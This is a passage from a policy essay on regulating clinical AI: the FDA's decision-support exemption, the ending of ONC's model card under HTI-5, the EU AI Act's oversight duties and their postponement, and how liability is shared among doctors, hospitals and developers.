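In practice, the software will often determine that only one option is appropriate. If it is wrong, the doctor sees only the wrong answer. But a list is not necessarily safer. In the experiment with American radiologists, those who saw five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice much more often than those who saw one.

In the second change, the FDA removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the support condition, according to the National Law Review. The agency now considers urgency mainly under the independent-review condition, together with how automated the software is. A sepsis alarm is a device under both versions.

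### A score, an image reader and a record summary

The table applies the test to three kinds of software. The LLM in the last column summarises a patient's record and suggests next steps.

| Condition | CURB-65 calculator | Mammogram reader | LLM record summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Yes | No | Yes, if it uses only written reports and single results |
| Medical information | Yes | No | Yes |
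| Support for a professional | Yes, or the FDA would probably not enforce the rules | No, if it gives a specific diagnosis | Yes, if it offers options |
| Independent review | Yes, unless the decision is urgent | Makes no difference, because it is already a device | Unclear for a long record |
| Likely result | Exempt | Device | Depends on how the FDA interprets "review" |

A CURB-65 calculator can show its whole formula. The guidance lists a similar program, which offers order options for adults with pneumonia symptoms, among those that can be exempt. But if its output were an instruction to move a patient to intensive care immediately, the calculator might become a device even though its arithmetic was the same. Likewise, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few familiar measurements, but a version that predicts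 them for the next 24 hours is a device.

Software that reads mammograms is a device however well it explains its output, because it analyses images. A program that works from the radiologist's written report can be exempt. The FDA's guidance describes one that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA counts it as a device only because the developer discloses too little. Doctors aren't told which inputs it considers, whether the developer tested it on independent and representative data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

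If the developer disclosed all this, the same algorithm could become exempt. It would be no more accurate than before, and nobody would have to show that doctors used the new information to catch its errors.

The difficulty for the LLM is the length of the record. The guidance includes patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify. A developer could link every statement in a summary to its source and list any missing data, but the FDA also expects recommendations to rest on inputs that don't omit material information. A doctor can't tell from the links whether the unopened notes contain anything important.

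The guidance recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overload, but sets no limit on how much source material a professional may have to review. Its examples of exempt software assume that the professional will have enough time to review it. Few doctors have the four hours it would take to read the median Wisconsin emergency record. Most summaries of such a record could meet the requirement for independent review if links to sources are enough, but hardly any could if the review includes checking for omissions.

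The FDA is considering separate rules for generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper (Reuter, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, 2026), which creates no new duties. Under the paper's approach, the FDA would weigh how independently a device acts against how serious a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that submitted those comments, supports the general idea. By November the agency had received hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

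The rules also leave gaps in practice. The guidance classifies sepsis alarms as devices, along with software that uses hourly measurements to warn that a patient is getting worse. Yet Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe emergency-department risk scores as often locally developed and unregulated.

### The end of the federal model card

Since January 2025, federal certification rules have also required developers of health record software to give hospitals 31 facts about each predictive AI tool, including who paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. A letter from the California Attorney General (2026) compares this "model card" to a nutrition label.

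The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has decided to drop the model card requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), usually called HTI-5, also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. In early December the model card is therefore still legally required, but only for about three more weeks.

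ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version removes only 14, but ONC kept its plan to end the model card. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the agency's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

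A large majority of those who commented on the proposal opposed ending the card. Some replied that its main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy AI and oversee its safety, not clinicians. This objection is strong because a committee choosing between two sepsis models needs to know how each one performed in tests, even if no nurse ever looks it up. Before the rule was final, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) also warned that it would weaken oversight. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

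The FDA recommends that exempt software come with a description of its data and validation studies so that doctors can review its advice. But ONC, which belongs to the same government department, concluded that clinicians rarely read such descriptions. Doctors may pay more attention to the patient-specific facts that the FDA wants alongside each output. Still, if ONC is right, the FDA's test for exempting software from device regulation relies heavily on information that doctors rarely read.

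### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with the person doing the checking. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles come close to requiring effective control, although Article 26 does not specifically mention time for checking.

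Neither article applies to high-risk medical AI yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as another law firm explains in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, which include emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
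| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The compliance company Secure Privacy gives the original dates and puts medical devices in the later group. Until that group's date, European device law still covers diagnostic software.

Even after those dates, developers and hospitals will find it easier to show that oversight exists than that it works. A developer can point to a button for rejecting the output, and a hospital can point to a training certificate. Making clinicians aware of automation bias may not help much. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even in experts.

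Gan and Gan also observe that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Suppose a hospital appoints a radiologist in 2028 who has read scans unaided for twenty years. She has the necessary competence on her first day. If she loses it by 2033, the hospital is arguably breaking Article 26, but nobody would know without testing her unaided performance.

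Other industries have more specific rules. An American nuclear reactor operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. But three years later, a government inspector found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at this, and could not easily find out how often they did it.

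### The doctor's exposure

In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline physicians, adopted a policy in 2024 that also holds physicians responsible for their use of AI. The federation can't discipline anyone itself, but its policies guide the state boards that can. If a patient sues, a court generally decides separately whether the doctor provided the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have provided and, if not, whether that harmed the patient. When an AI tool is new, it may be unclear whether a competent colleague would have followed its recommendation.

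An endocrinologist who follows an AI tool's warning of cancer in a thyroid lump, despite disagreeing with it, may have to defend the treatment if the tool is wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that if she overrides the tool and it is right, she may be liable for the delay in diagnosing and treating the cancer. She also has to reassure a patient who may know about the warning.

These risks may be very unequal. Suppose 100 patients have lumps that she considers harmless but the tool flags, and four of them have cancer. If she always follows the tool, 96 patients have an unnecessary biopsy. If she always overrides it, four have a delayed diagnosis, each with an ignored warning on file. If one in four delayed diagnoses leads to a legal claim, but only one in 1,000 unnecessary biopsies does, she would face on average one claim for always overriding the tool and about 0.1 for always following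 it.

These numbers are invented, and biopsies for all 100 patients might or might not be good medicine. But the example illustrates how liability can give doctors a reason to follow AI even when they think it is wrong. A hospital that wants doctors to judge cases independently would have to protect those who override the AI for good, documented reasons.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that having a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The approach, borrowed from engineering, promises safety while letting hospitals introduce AI quickly. But it requires clinicians, who are already short of time, to oversee opaque algorithms as well as care for patients, and to interpret each output in light of the patient's circumstances and values. If they approve a wrong output, they become the final guarantors of a system somebody else designed.

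A *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), describes human oversight of medical AI as more symbolic than substantive. AHRQ notes that using the clinician as the "final filter" depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

A court can hold both doctor and developer liable, so making the doctor responsible does not by itself release the developer. Responsibility shifts to the doctor when a regulator requires less of the developer because a doctor will review the output, as under the American exemption. The burden on doctors is also greatest where other safeguards are weakest. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that radiology AI is subject to device regulation, whereas the generative AI that doctors use in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated.

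### The case for keeping the clinician responsible

One reason to hold doctors partly responsible is that they are often the only people who both see the AI's output and know the patient. If the software recommends a drug and the patient mentions a serious allergy to it, the doctor can prevent the harm but the developer can't. Responsibility also gives doctors a reason to ask about allergies and listen to the answer. Without it, more doctors might disengage.

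Patients also need someone who owes them a duty of care and can explain a decision. Gitau defends human oversight as an ethical commitment to keep authority and accountability with the clinical expert, in line with the World Health Organization's principle that people should make the final decision. If responsibility were spread among a developer, a hospital and a doctor, each might blame the others, delaying an answer for the patient. Gitau acknowledges that the AI Act does not settle how the three should share responsibility.

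Holding doctors responsible can improve only the checks they are able to make. A doctor who fears being sued may open one more note, but that won't reveal a drop in the AI's accuracy that shows up only across thousands of patients. It therefore makes sense to divide responsibility according to who can find each kind of fault.

| Fault | Who can best find it | What they could have to show |
|---|---|---|
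| The output conflicts with what the patient says | Clinician | The reason for the final decision |
| The model misses most cases at one hospital | Hospital | Repeated tests on its own patients |
| The model is unreliable for children | Developer | Accuracy for each age group |
| An update makes the model worse | Developer and hospital | Tests of each new version |

### Duties for developers and hospitals

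Liability law can give developers a stronger reason to find these faults. A 2024 EU directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. An injured patient won't have to prove that the developer was careless, but will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Developers might respond by testing more thoroughly, or by charging more and avoiding risky uses.

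Hospitals are the natural place to monitor AI across patients. The federal model card is ending, so Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the card's 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. Hospitals should also track how each tool performs locally and record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes.

A Medicare pilot, in which AI helps decide in advance whether the programme will pay for a treatment, shows the value of such records. In Texas, the AI approved 62 of every 100 requests, and clinicians then approved 22 of the 38 it did not approve, bringing the total to 84. The public knows this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued to obtain them. The figures don't show how many of the AI's approvals were wrong, and the reviewers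 were assessing payment requests, not treating the patients. A hospital that kept similar records would still have to link them to patients' outcomes.

### Approved use without a doctor

A regulator can also approve some AI to work without a doctor's check. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. The evidence came from the trial in 900 people described earlier, so the software had to perform well enough without a human to correct it. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures, which would put responsibility with those who can change the software.

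The case for wider autonomous use grows stronger as models improve. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to complex reasoning tasks on which AI alone outperformed people who had access to the same AI, but acknowledges that these studies don't reflect the full range of clinical practice. A regulator could approve autonomy one task at a time, starting where the outcome is easy to measure and staff can quickly withdraw a failing system.

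American law gives developers a reason to keep a doctor involved even if the doctor doesn't improve the result. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes medical recommendations directly to patients is a device, but software that sends the same recommendations to a doctor can be exempt if it meets the other conditions. A developer might therefore avoid device regulation by adding a reviewer who has only a minute to check and rarely catches an error. Congress or the FDA could remove that incentive by exempting a product only if doctors using it under realistic time limits pass a test with known errors. They would have to catch enough of the product's mistakes without rejecting too much of its good advice.
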